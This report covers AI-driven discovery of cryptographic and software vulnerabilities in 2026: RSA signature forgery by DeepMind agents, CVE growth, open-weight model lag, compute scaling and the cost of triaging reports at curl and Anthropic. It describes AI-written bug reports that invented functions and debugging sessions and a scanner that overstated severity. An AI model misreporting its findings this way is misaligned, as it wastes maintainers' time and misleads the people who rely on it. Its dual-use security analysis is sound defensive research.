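A cryptographic scheme can be weak even if every program that uses it is correct. Its security depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice, and a faster way to solve that problem weakens every product that relies on the scheme. Searching for these weaknesses suits AI agents, as searching for software bugs does, because an agent can test its ideas without asking anyone. For example, it can check whether a forged digital signature passes verification.

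RSA, a widely used cryptographic scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Anyone who factors a key, meaning they find its two primes, can sign documents as the key's owner. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and outside cryptographers announced two results on 1024-bit RSA, an old version with relatively short keys.

Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two DeepMind agents forged an RSA signature without factoring the key, using 391 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). A different group had demonstrated the attack on the same key in September with 1,380 core-years, about 3.5 times as much. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their errors without a person debugging by hand. Most of the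 reduction came from more efficient code and better organisation of the calculation, not from a new way to break RSA.

The calculation took 3.2 days and the September experiment took five months, but the two times are not comparable because DeepMind used up to 300,000 cores and a software simulation of the signing device, whereas the earlier group worked with real hardware. A real attacker would need a signing service that answered about four billion requests containing data the attacker chose. Still, factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years, so the attack requires far less computation for anyone who has that access.

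The other result would reduce the computation needed to factor many 1024-bit keys together. The method starts with preparation that all the keys share, which takes about as much computation as factoring one key does now. Each key then takes about a thirtieth of that amount, so *n* keys would take roughly 1 + *n*/30 times the computation that one key takes now. Thirty keys would take about as much as two do now, but a single key would take slightly more than it does now. Antipov points out that this estimate comes from a mathematical model and that nobody has implemented the method.

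Neither result threatens current practice much. US standards have long ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit keys, but still allow systems to verify old signatures. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

AI had already helped to find weaknesses in newer designs. In July 2026 an Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview developed an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Halving a 128-bit key would reduce the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of $100,000. The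 model also improved an attack on AES, the most common method for encrypting data, but only on a version weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. Neither attack put any system in use at risk.

The latest results come from a Claude model that Anthropic uses only for internal research. On November 30, 2026, the company released four papers about lattice problems, the mathematics behind the new encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the standards, and the other three support their security. Such an attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

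Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Without more detail, outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings are. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that the usual definitions of security already account for any efficient attacker, including an AI system. It remains unknown whether the underlying problems are as hard as cryptographers have assumed.

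### What the public records show

CVE records track software flaws independently of AI companies' announcements. The catalogue gained 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, about 2.3 times as many. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of new records per month rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report in The Register that the year's total passed 100,000 on November 13.

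The increase covers every class of vulnerability. Two thirds of it comes from six of the organisations that issue records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. Records that software makers issue for their own products grew 2.8-fold, having never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third parties, such as outside researchers, grew only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far. That seems reasonable, since owners already had access to their code before something evidently changed in 2026.

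The flaws also look more serious. The share of records rated High or Critical, meaning at least 7 on a standard ten-point scale, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. A change in who issues records doesn't explain this. With the mix of issuers held at that of 2025, the share rose by about four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025, and then by eleven points to 57% in the latest months. Among flaws whose age is known, reports of severe ones at least ten years old also increased severalfold.

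The records from January to October 2026 credit 10,326 distinct finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to finders with no earlier credit. That share was 51% in 2025, after falling every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without a track record can now find vulnerabilities. That is probably part of the explanation, but the data identify finders only by name, so a new company or pseudonym can look like a newcomer even if experts are behind it. AISLE, for example, reported flaws in the data-transfer tool curl under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater". Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder.

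Few records name an AI system. There were 268 in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which is 2.4–2.8% of all records in each quarter. A record counts only if its credit, or a list from an AI lab or vendor, names the system or its operator. Someone who finds a flaw with an AI agent can take the credit personally. A company that scans its own code may credit nobody, and records grew fastest for companies' own products. The true share is therefore higher than 2.8%, but the catalogue doesn't show how much higher.

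The named cases make up about 4% of the increase between the two years, but AI could account for nearly all of it. AI is the most likely main cause because of the timing and because the increase reached so many kinds of software at once, but other changes in how organisations look for and report flaws may have contributed.

The missing names also make comparisons between AI and human findings unreliable. Records that name an AI system have about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers. But those other records probably include many AI findings under human names, which would hide any difference, so the similar shares might not mean that AI systems find flaws of ordinary severity.

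Attackers have even less reason to say how they found a flaw. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day in a popular open-source system. The flaw would have let them bypass two-factor authentication, but Google stopped the attempt and told the developer. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google inferred the use of AI from the attackers' code, which had excessive explanatory comments and an invented severity rating. More careful attackers could remove such signs.

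### How quickly open-weight models follow

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, and its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. Restrictions such as Project Glasswing's therefore work only until an open-weight model can do what the restricted models can. Estimates of how long that takes range from about four to ten months, or longer for expert-level precision. They differ partly because they measure different things.

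| Who estimated it | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented result on real software by an unaided system, and the first by one with an open-weight model | About 10 months at capable precision, 14 at expert precision |
| Lbath and colleagues | Best scores of open-weight and closed models on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (likely range 5.4–10) |
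| UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | Scores on sets of cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One model, GLM 5.3, and the strongest US models | About 4 months |

The delays estimated from real software are the longest because they include the time after a model's release that it takes to build a system around the model, search real code, have a maintainer confirm the findings and publish the result. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat these delays as upper limits. The capable rating dates from April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws found by an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The expert rating is based on one October study of a single production codebase, where 94.5% of the reports from a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

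Benchmarks avoid the wait because anyone can run them on the day a model is released. Lbath and colleagues estimated the eight-month figure by fitting parallel lines to 104 record scores, one line for closed models and one for open-weight models, and measuring the time between them. This method assumes that both groups improve at the same rate. Benchmarks also supply prepared targets, so a model that scores well may still have trouble building and running ordinary software.

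The most direct comparison is between Mythos Preview and GLM 5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, four months after Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test on browser engines, GLM 5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the test covers only one kind of software. The gap between the two models was also somewhat longer than four months, because Mythos Preview had existed for at least several weeks before its announcement.

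The shorter estimates are probably the better guide to when attackers could obtain a given ability, because an attacker doesn't have to publish anything. The evidence on patching by open-weight models is still mostly indirect. On a benchmark of real CVEs, DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the flaws, close to the 81–84% for two recent OpenAI models. Lbath and colleagues found no direct evidence that an open-weight model had patched real software without help.

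## How the returns change as more computing is spent

Anyone with an open-weight model can repeat a search as many times as they can pay for the computing. The gain from each repetition depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this relationship for fuzzers before language models could search code well.

### Why each new flaw costs more

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines need half the time to find the same flaws. On a benchmark of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. However, each additional flaw found in the same time multiplied the number of machines needed. With 32 times as many machines, an eight-minute run on the same benchmark would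 find only about four more vulnerabilities.

Even these figures are optimistic. Böhme and Falk calculated them by scaling down the times they had recorded, which assumes that all machines share every discovery immediately. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that did not share discoveries did much worse.

The reason is easiest to see with a formula. Suppose that a random input has a probability *pᵢ* of triggering flaw *i*. The chance that *n* inputs all miss it is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected number of different flaws found after *n* inputs is

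*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all the flaws in the program. A single rare flaw works like a lottery, in which twice as many tickets give nearly twice the chance of winning. A whole set of flaws works more like a collection of baseball cards. The first few packs contain mostly new cards, and later ones contain mostly duplicates.

How fast the returns shrink depends on how much the probabilities differ. In a program where one input in 2 triggers the first flaw, one in 4 the second, one in 8 the third, and so on, about 1,000 inputs would find 10 flaws, 2,000 would find 11, and a million would find 20, so each doubling adds one flaw. If the program had 50 flaws at each level of difficulty, each doubling would add 50. Returns can therefore diminish while a program still has many flaws. The pattern would not hold if every flaw were equally hard to find, but Böhme and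 Falk's data fit the case where difficulty varies well.

The result matters for attackers as well as defenders. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. An attacker who wanted to find another five beyond those would need 250 million machines, because each additional flaw multiplies the number needed by about 2.5. But an attacker who wanted to find the same five before Google fixes them would need only 2.5 million.

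### What reasoning about code changes

Several fuzzing specialists responded to the paper by arguing that a better fuzzer helps more than extra machines. A fuzzer programmed with the rules of a file format, for example, reaches more code with a fraction of the computing. In the formula, a better method raises some of the probabilities, and language models can raise them enormously. A random input had almost no chance of triggering the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, but one of about a thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview found it.

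A model's runs still vary. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 AI setups twice each on the same code. Depending on the setup, a single run found, on average, 68–91% of the flaws that the two runs found together. The formula still describes repeated runs if *n* is the number of runs instead of inputs. A system that records what it has already tried, as Cloudflare's does, can avoid some duplication.

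The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how an AI agent's success rate changes with its budget for a single attempt, set in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In each capture-the-flag task, the agent had to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

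This is much like the fuzzing result, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why. On 78 security tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Each doubling of the token budget let agents complete only a further share of the tasks because the tasks varied so much in length, even though the tokens needed did not grow exponentially with length. Reasoning models seem to shift the curve a long way without changing its general shape.

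Newer models also gain more from each doubling of the token budget. At an 80% success rate, the strongest models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. On simulated multi-step attacks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released by February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

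AISI found that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running an exploit. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget. Extra computing is therefore likely to help more with memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm, than with flaws that depend on an organisation's unwritten rules.

Longer attempts are not always the best use of money. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests alongside AISI, recommends measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when attempts are very short, because few succeed. It falls as attempts get longer, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. At that point, starting again is probably better.

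These tests were also easier to budget for than a real search because every task had a solution. When an agent finds nothing in real code, it might need a larger budget, or the code might have no flaw.

### What a confirmed flaw costs

Galea Curmi and Wilde compared the costs of 24 setups on a working product that passes requests to language models. The tool selected about 150 of the product's files to examine. Nobody had published the flaws when the scans ran, so the models could not have memorised them from public reports. The table shows six of the setups, averaged over two runs.

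| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run | Cost per flaw | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | $0.87 | $105 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | $0.11 | $12 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (at list prices) | 93.5 | $0.05 | $5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | $1.25 | $108 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | $2.90 | $135 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | $0.01 | $0.20 |

The costs cover the documented charges for running the models, some estimated from list prices, but not building the tool or reviewing the findings. A flaw found in both runs counts twice. Counting each of GLM-5.3's 160 distinct flaws once raises its cost per flaw from $0.87 to about $1.32. On the other hand, the same runs found many ordinary bugs, and the calculation assigns none of the cost to them.

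Other searches have cost far more per flaw. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost a few hundred dollars per finding, and two leading teams in the AI Cyber Challenge spent $940 and $2,400 per distinct proof, including cloud computing and patching. Much of the difference probably comes from the targets. Experts had been auditing OpenBSD for decades, whereas a less prominent product may still have many easy-to-find flaws. A price of a dollar per flaw is therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding the next serious flaw in a browser.

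The cost per flaw also rose within the experiment when a model searched more thoroughly. With minimal instructions, GLM-5.1 found about 30 flaws per run at $0.44 each. With detailed instructions, which listed kinds of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false alarms, it found about 71. Each run cost five times as much, so each extra flaw cost about $1.40.

Switching models can be a better use of money than running the same one again. Together, all the runs found 265 distinct security flaws. GLM-5.3 found the most, but its two runs missed 40% of the total, and 38 flaws appeared in only one model's results. The researchers also confirmed 65 other defects that none of the 48 main runs had found, though these may include ordinary bugs.

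Falling prices could offset much of the rising cost of finding new flaws. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will eventually fall 4.7-fold a year, based on how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped. At that rate, the same budget would buy a little over two more doublings of computing each year. If each doubling kept revealing a similar number of new flaws, a team could keep finding them at a steady pace without spending more.

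### Sparse or plentiful flaws

Every fix leaves attackers with noticeably less to find if a program has few flaws. If it has a great many, attackers can use others, so finding flaws one at a time does little for security. The security writer Bruce Schneier described these possibilities in 2014 as sparse and plentiful vulnerabilities. The distinction also affects whether searching is worthwhile at all, since publishing a flaw helps attackers reach anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

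Earlier studies differed on whether mature software runs out of flaws. According to Lbath and colleagues, Eric Rescorla's 2005 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found no clear sign that it does. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that discoveries in OpenBSD had declined after years of audits. Both results could hold if OpenBSD's audits were unusually thorough. But the flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was already in OpenBSD when Ozment and Schechter published their study. They measured a decline in the flaws that people could find at the time, which does not necessarily mean that the total had declined.

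One method can therefore nearly run out of flaws to find while almost all the flaws that another method could find remain. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* supports this. It describes a two-month scan of open-source projects with AI agents by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 8% of the findings were memory errors, miscalculations or ways to overload a program, the kinds of flaw that fuzzers find best. Most of the rest were errors in logic, such as failing to check whether a user may open a file.

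Changes in method have also produced more findings in the same software. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes work on the Linux kernel by Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University. They found about 300 vulnerabilities with older GPT models. The count rose to about 600 after they added more structured workflows, and to about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. The team could not write reports quickly enough, so maintainers had probably not confirmed all of these. But unless most of the later findings were false, the first 300 were not close to the total.

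AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that every improvement in AI exposes flaws that were out of reach before, and that the supply of flaws is finite but far from exhausted. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells vulnerability discovery, but it did find flaws in FFmpeg after Mythos Preview had searched the code, which supports the argument.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses a more extreme possibility, that vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense because there is always another one between any two. In software, density would mean that a long enough search always turns up another vulnerability. A more concrete example of abundance is the product that Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned, where a search of about 150 files found 265 confirmed security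 flaws. Many of these may be minor, since maintainers have told the researchers that the models tend to overstate severity.

The public records for 2026 show no sign that old flaws are running out. From July to October, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues found increases of this size in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Most of the increase came from the general surge in reports, but old flaws also rose by 6–9 percentage points as a share of flaws with a known age. Outside the kernel, researchers know the age of only 2–3% of recorded flaws, so the trend could differ in the rest.

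It is hard to tell from these records whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. A search would begin with a burst of old flaws even if it were about to exhaust a small stock. Flaws found per dollar or per hour of computing would be a more useful measure, but the public records don't include how much anyone searched.

### Whether the surge will end

Some security specialists expect discoveries to peak and then fall. Tony Anscombe, writing for WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, argues that AI could eventually work through the software of the past thirty years, while developers use the same tools to check new code before release. He presents this as an optimistic view and admits that it might be "just a dream".

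Discoveries can continue after an initial surge because new code keeps adding flaws. Suppose a large program contains 1,000 flaws that current tools can find. Each month, its owners find and fix 10% of those that remain, while new code adds 20. They find 100 in the first month and about 43 a month a year later. Eventually they find about 20 a month, as many as new code adds, and about 200 flaws remain undiscovered at any time.

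Searching harder would reduce the number of flaws left in the program, but in the long run it would not change the number found each month. If the search found 20% of the remaining flaws each month, discoveries would still settle at 20 a month, but only about 100 flaws would remain. Checking new code before release reduces both numbers. If it caught half of the new flaws, the original search would settle at 10 discoveries a month, with 100 flaws remaining. But if AI tools led developers to release much more code, new flaws could arrive faster even if each line were safer.

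The rate of discoveries in OSS-Fuzz followed roughly this pattern, falling steeply at first and then staying low and steady. But OSS-Fuzz used much the same method throughout. A new AI model that can find another 500 existing flaws would restart the surge in the example, even if developers had stopped writing code. The surge will therefore end only if improvements in AI slow down, or at least if each improvement exposes fewer flaws than the one before.

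Lbath and colleagues outline a scenario in which discoveries peak when three practitioners expect them to, then halve every 10 to 24 months. They based the decline on what happened after fuzzing and audits were introduced in the past. Other specialists they cite argue that fixing flaws one at a time will never catch up. The count of new CVE records was still rising in October 2026, so the forecasts could not yet be tested against a peak. A brief fall would not prove that discoveries had peaked, because maintainers and cataloguers might just have fallen behind.

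### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then seeing how many marked fish appear in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many flaws a piece of software has if two teams search it separately.

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws, a second finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found 30 of the first team's 200, or 15%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 150 are 15% of the total, which must be about 1,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

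200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The teams have found 320 different flaws, so about 680 remain. If only 3 flaws appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 10,000, and the teams would have found less than 4% of them. An overlap this small makes the estimate very uncertain. One more match would lower it to 7,500, and one fewer would raise it to 15,000.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is rarely true, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. For example, a program might have 200 easy flaws and 9,800 hard ones, and each team might have a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. Each team would then find about 198 flaws, with about 51 in common, and the method would estimate a total of about 770 flaws instead of the true 10,000.

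This problem is worse when the teams use similar models. The models were probably trained on much of the same public code and many of the same published vulnerabilities, so they may detect the same kinds of mistakes. The calculation leaves out flaws that neither model can detect, so the teams could find nearly all the same flaws and wrongly conclude that few remain.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's data provide a real case for testing the method. GLM-5.3's two runs found an average of 121 flaws each and 160 different flaws between them, so they had 82 in common. Treating the runs as two independent teams gives an estimate of at most 179 flaws in total. All the models together found 265, so the estimate was at least 32% below the number of flaws already known.

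Different models' findings seem to overlap less, though the evidence is mixed. When Unit 42 compared models on 14 projects, the most productive one found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found. Even the least productive found 93 that the others missed. The models' findings also differed more on larger projects. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that only 14% of flaws were unique to one model, but they used many more models, so each flaw had more chances of being found again.

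Searching different places causes the opposite error. If one team examines only the code that reads files and another only the code that handles logins, they will have no findings in common, and the estimate will be infinite however few flaws the program has.

Both errors make Unit 42's full scan hard to interpret. It covered 3,915 projects and produced 14,090 findings, of which only 85 matched vulnerabilities in public sources. Most of the 85 became public two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them. The 0.6% overlap could mean that a great many flaws remain undiscovered, but a capture-recapture estimate also requires the total that others found in the same projects, which Unit 42 does not give. The method would estimate about 166,000 flaws if that total were 1,000, but only about 17,000 if it were 100.

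Even with the missing number, the estimate would probably be too high. Other teams' findings may still be private while maintainers work on fixes, so the true overlap is probably more than 85. About 98% of the projects were Go or JavaScript and TypeScript packages, many of them small, and other teams may never have examined most of them. Unit 42 also reports 4,141 cases in which a faulty component exposed an application. If the total of 14,090 includes these cases, it counts some flaws several times, and the individual cases would be unlikely to have separate public records.

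The findings also warrant some caution. Unit 42's system replayed a working test for each one in a clean environment, which is stronger evidence than a model's assessment, but most maintainers had not yet judged them. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against unpatched flaws and so benefits if customers believe there are many.

A 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that others rediscover 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. This older estimate has similar limits. It predates AI agents that could search code, and it concerns flaws that somebody had chosen to keep secret, which may have been harder to find than average.

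Böhme and Falk's result implies that extra effort helps more with rediscovering known flaws than with finding new ones, because the time needed to find a particular flaw falls in proportion to the effort. If ten times as much effort went into searching the same software in the same way, the yearly rediscovery rate would rise from 5.7% to about 44%. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days would rise from 1.4% to about 13%, and the chance within 30 days would be about 5%. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, but it shows why a disclosure period that was reasonable in 2017 might now be too long.

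Unit 42's 85 matches imply a lower rate, of 3–4% a year if they all arose over about two months, which is close to the older estimate. But this is an average over thousands of mostly obscure packages, and it leaves out unpublished rediscoveries. Collisions should be more common in widely used software, because attackers and researchers are both more likely to search it. In October 2026, for example, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks.

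## What it costs to tell real flaws from false ones

GLM-5.3 found flaws for about a dollar each, but that excludes the cost of having people check whether each finding is real, which can be far higher than the cost of the search. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

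Half an hour per report may be too little. Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, says each report takes hours to days to assess. When searching is this cheap, the number of confirmed flaws depends mainly on how many reports people can check. A team that can review 50 reports a week gains little from a tool that produces 500, unless it has another way to pick out the best 50.

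### How false alarms add up

Suppose a tool examines *N* places in a program. A share *b* of them contain a flaw (the base rate). The tool reports a share *d* of the flawed places (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the safe ones (the false-positive rate). It then produces *Nbd* real reports and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones, so

precision = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

If a tool checks 10,000 places, of which 200 (2%) are flawed, and detects 80% of the flaws, it finds 160. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 safe places, it adds 490 false reports, and only about a quarter of its reports are real. In a second case, the tool tries to prove each candidate by running the program, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.2%. The table is based on the assumption that a person spends four hours on each report.

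| | 5% false-positive rate | 0.2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 160 | 160 |
| False reports | 490 | 20 |
| Precision | 25% | 89% |
| Staff hours | 2,600 | 720 |
| Staff hours per real flaw | 16 | 4.5 |

One person working 40 hours a week would need 65 weeks to check the first set of reports and 18 weeks to check the second. Finding more of the flaws would help much less. If a tool found all 200 flaws but still flagged 5% of safe places, 29% of its reports would be real flaws.

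Precision also falls as software gets safer. If the owners fix the 160 flaws and a new tool detects 80% of the remaining 40, it finds 32. At a 5% false-positive rate, it also produces about 500 false reports, and each real flaw takes 66 hours of staff time. At a 0.2% rate, each takes about 6.5 hours. Finding the last flaws therefore takes more staff time as well as more computing, and automatic proof matters most in software that people have already searched well.

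The example assumes that running proofs discards no real flaws. If the tool could not demonstrate 40 of the 160 real flaws, precision would still be 86%, but the owners would never hear about those 40. Most of the missed flaws would probably be hard to check automatically.

### Which flaws a machine can check

Memory errors are the easiest to confirm, because a sanitizer needs no information about what the program is for. But they may be a small share of the flaws that remain. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November. Only 14 of them (17%) came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented.

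Confirming an error in logic or permissions, such as the payroll leak, requires a statement of what the software is meant to allow. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent the project five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, recounts that curl's security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. Agents can read documentation too, so better tools should avoid some of these mistakes. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives examples of problems the project does not consider vulnerabilities, but few organisations write down so clearly what their software is supposed to allow.

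Misunderstanding what code is meant to do can introduce flaws as well as waste time. One AI report that curl received in November had the correct behaviour backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Other flaws matter only in certain installations. Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute* that curl's developers cannot see how other people use it, so they rate severity by considering curl alone. AI tools increasingly report strange combinations of options that do something unexpected but that no real application is likely to use. Fixing these problems protects almost nobody, even though the proofs work.

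Even a memory error can be easy to confirm but hard to rate. Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, describes one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which an Anthropic researcher reported in September 2026. It could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The report included a complete environment that reproduced the attack, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours. Outside that environment, the attack's success would depend on how memory was arranged, which differs between Linux distributions and applications. The team judged that most attempts would only cause a crash, and rated the flaw High instead of Critical.

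### Anthropic's backlog of candidates

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of candidate flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, it listed 37,966 candidates. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and judged 6,009 valid (94.2% of those reviewed). The firms reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the rate of disclosure.

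The firms had reviewed 1,752 findings by May, so they have since checked roughly 800 a month. At that pace, checking the remaining candidates would take about three years, even if the models found nothing more. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings confirmed as valid had gone to maintainers, though some of the others were duplicates that didn't need reporting. Anthropic sent maintainers a further 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them, and warns that these may include false positives.

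"Valid" means that a firm judged the flaw real, and firms can make mistakes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the count of valid flaws includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer will not fix. A maintainer might decline because the code is rarely reachable, or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags behind. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws.

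The 94.2% probably doesn't apply to the whole backlog. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings for review, and it counts every distinct crash or hypothesis a model produced as a candidate, so candidates further down the queue may be weaker. The findings that have come through so far also lean towards flaws that are easy to prove. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records listed on the dashboard concern memory errors, partly because many of the targets are written in C, where such errors are common. But curl is also written in C, and its share was 17%.

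Duplicates also add to the work of checking. Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many findings it had already reported duplicated others on its own list. The maintainers may have spent time on both copies.

### What curl's developers received

Maintainers who receive vulnerability reports face the same problem. The curl project began paying for valid reports in April 2019 and had received 477 reports by October 2024, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024). About 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described neither.

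In 2025, curl received many reports that a language model had largely made up. One, shown in Stenberg's slides, named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session. By early July, about 20% of the year's reports were such "AI slop" and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). The project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, in an attempt to reduce the flood, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026).

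The reports curl received got much better even as their number grew. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share of genuine vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%. Many more of the rest described ordinary bugs than before. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, so better models are a more likely explanation than the end of curl's payments.

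Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, puts the rate in May at more than one report a day. In late October, curl received about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At four hours each, checking ten reports a day would take five people working full time. Precision had recovered to its old level, but this did little to ease the workload because there were so many more reports.

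Accurate reports also take longer to deal with. A developer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function in minutes, but when a report correctly describes a bug, the developer has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Stenberg adds that AI-written reports are far too long and often repetitive, and asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words.

The latest detailed figures come from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects at the projects' request. On November 5, it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five (11%), all of low severity, and classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the correct behaviour backwards. Earlier in the year, ordinary bugs had made up about 43% of vulnerability reports. Stenberg concludes that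 the findings were of high quality but that the service labelled them vulnerabilities much too readily.

The gap between this 11% and the outside firms' 94% is smaller than it looks, because the firms' count includes real problems that a maintainer would not treat as vulnerabilities. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem. Curl had also recently raised its bar for low-severity flaws, and years of audits had probably left few serious ones to find. The rate was also low when a human expert was involved. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in June, presumably with OpenAI's models, after which curl had 22 issues to consider. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reports one confirmed vulnerability among them at that point.

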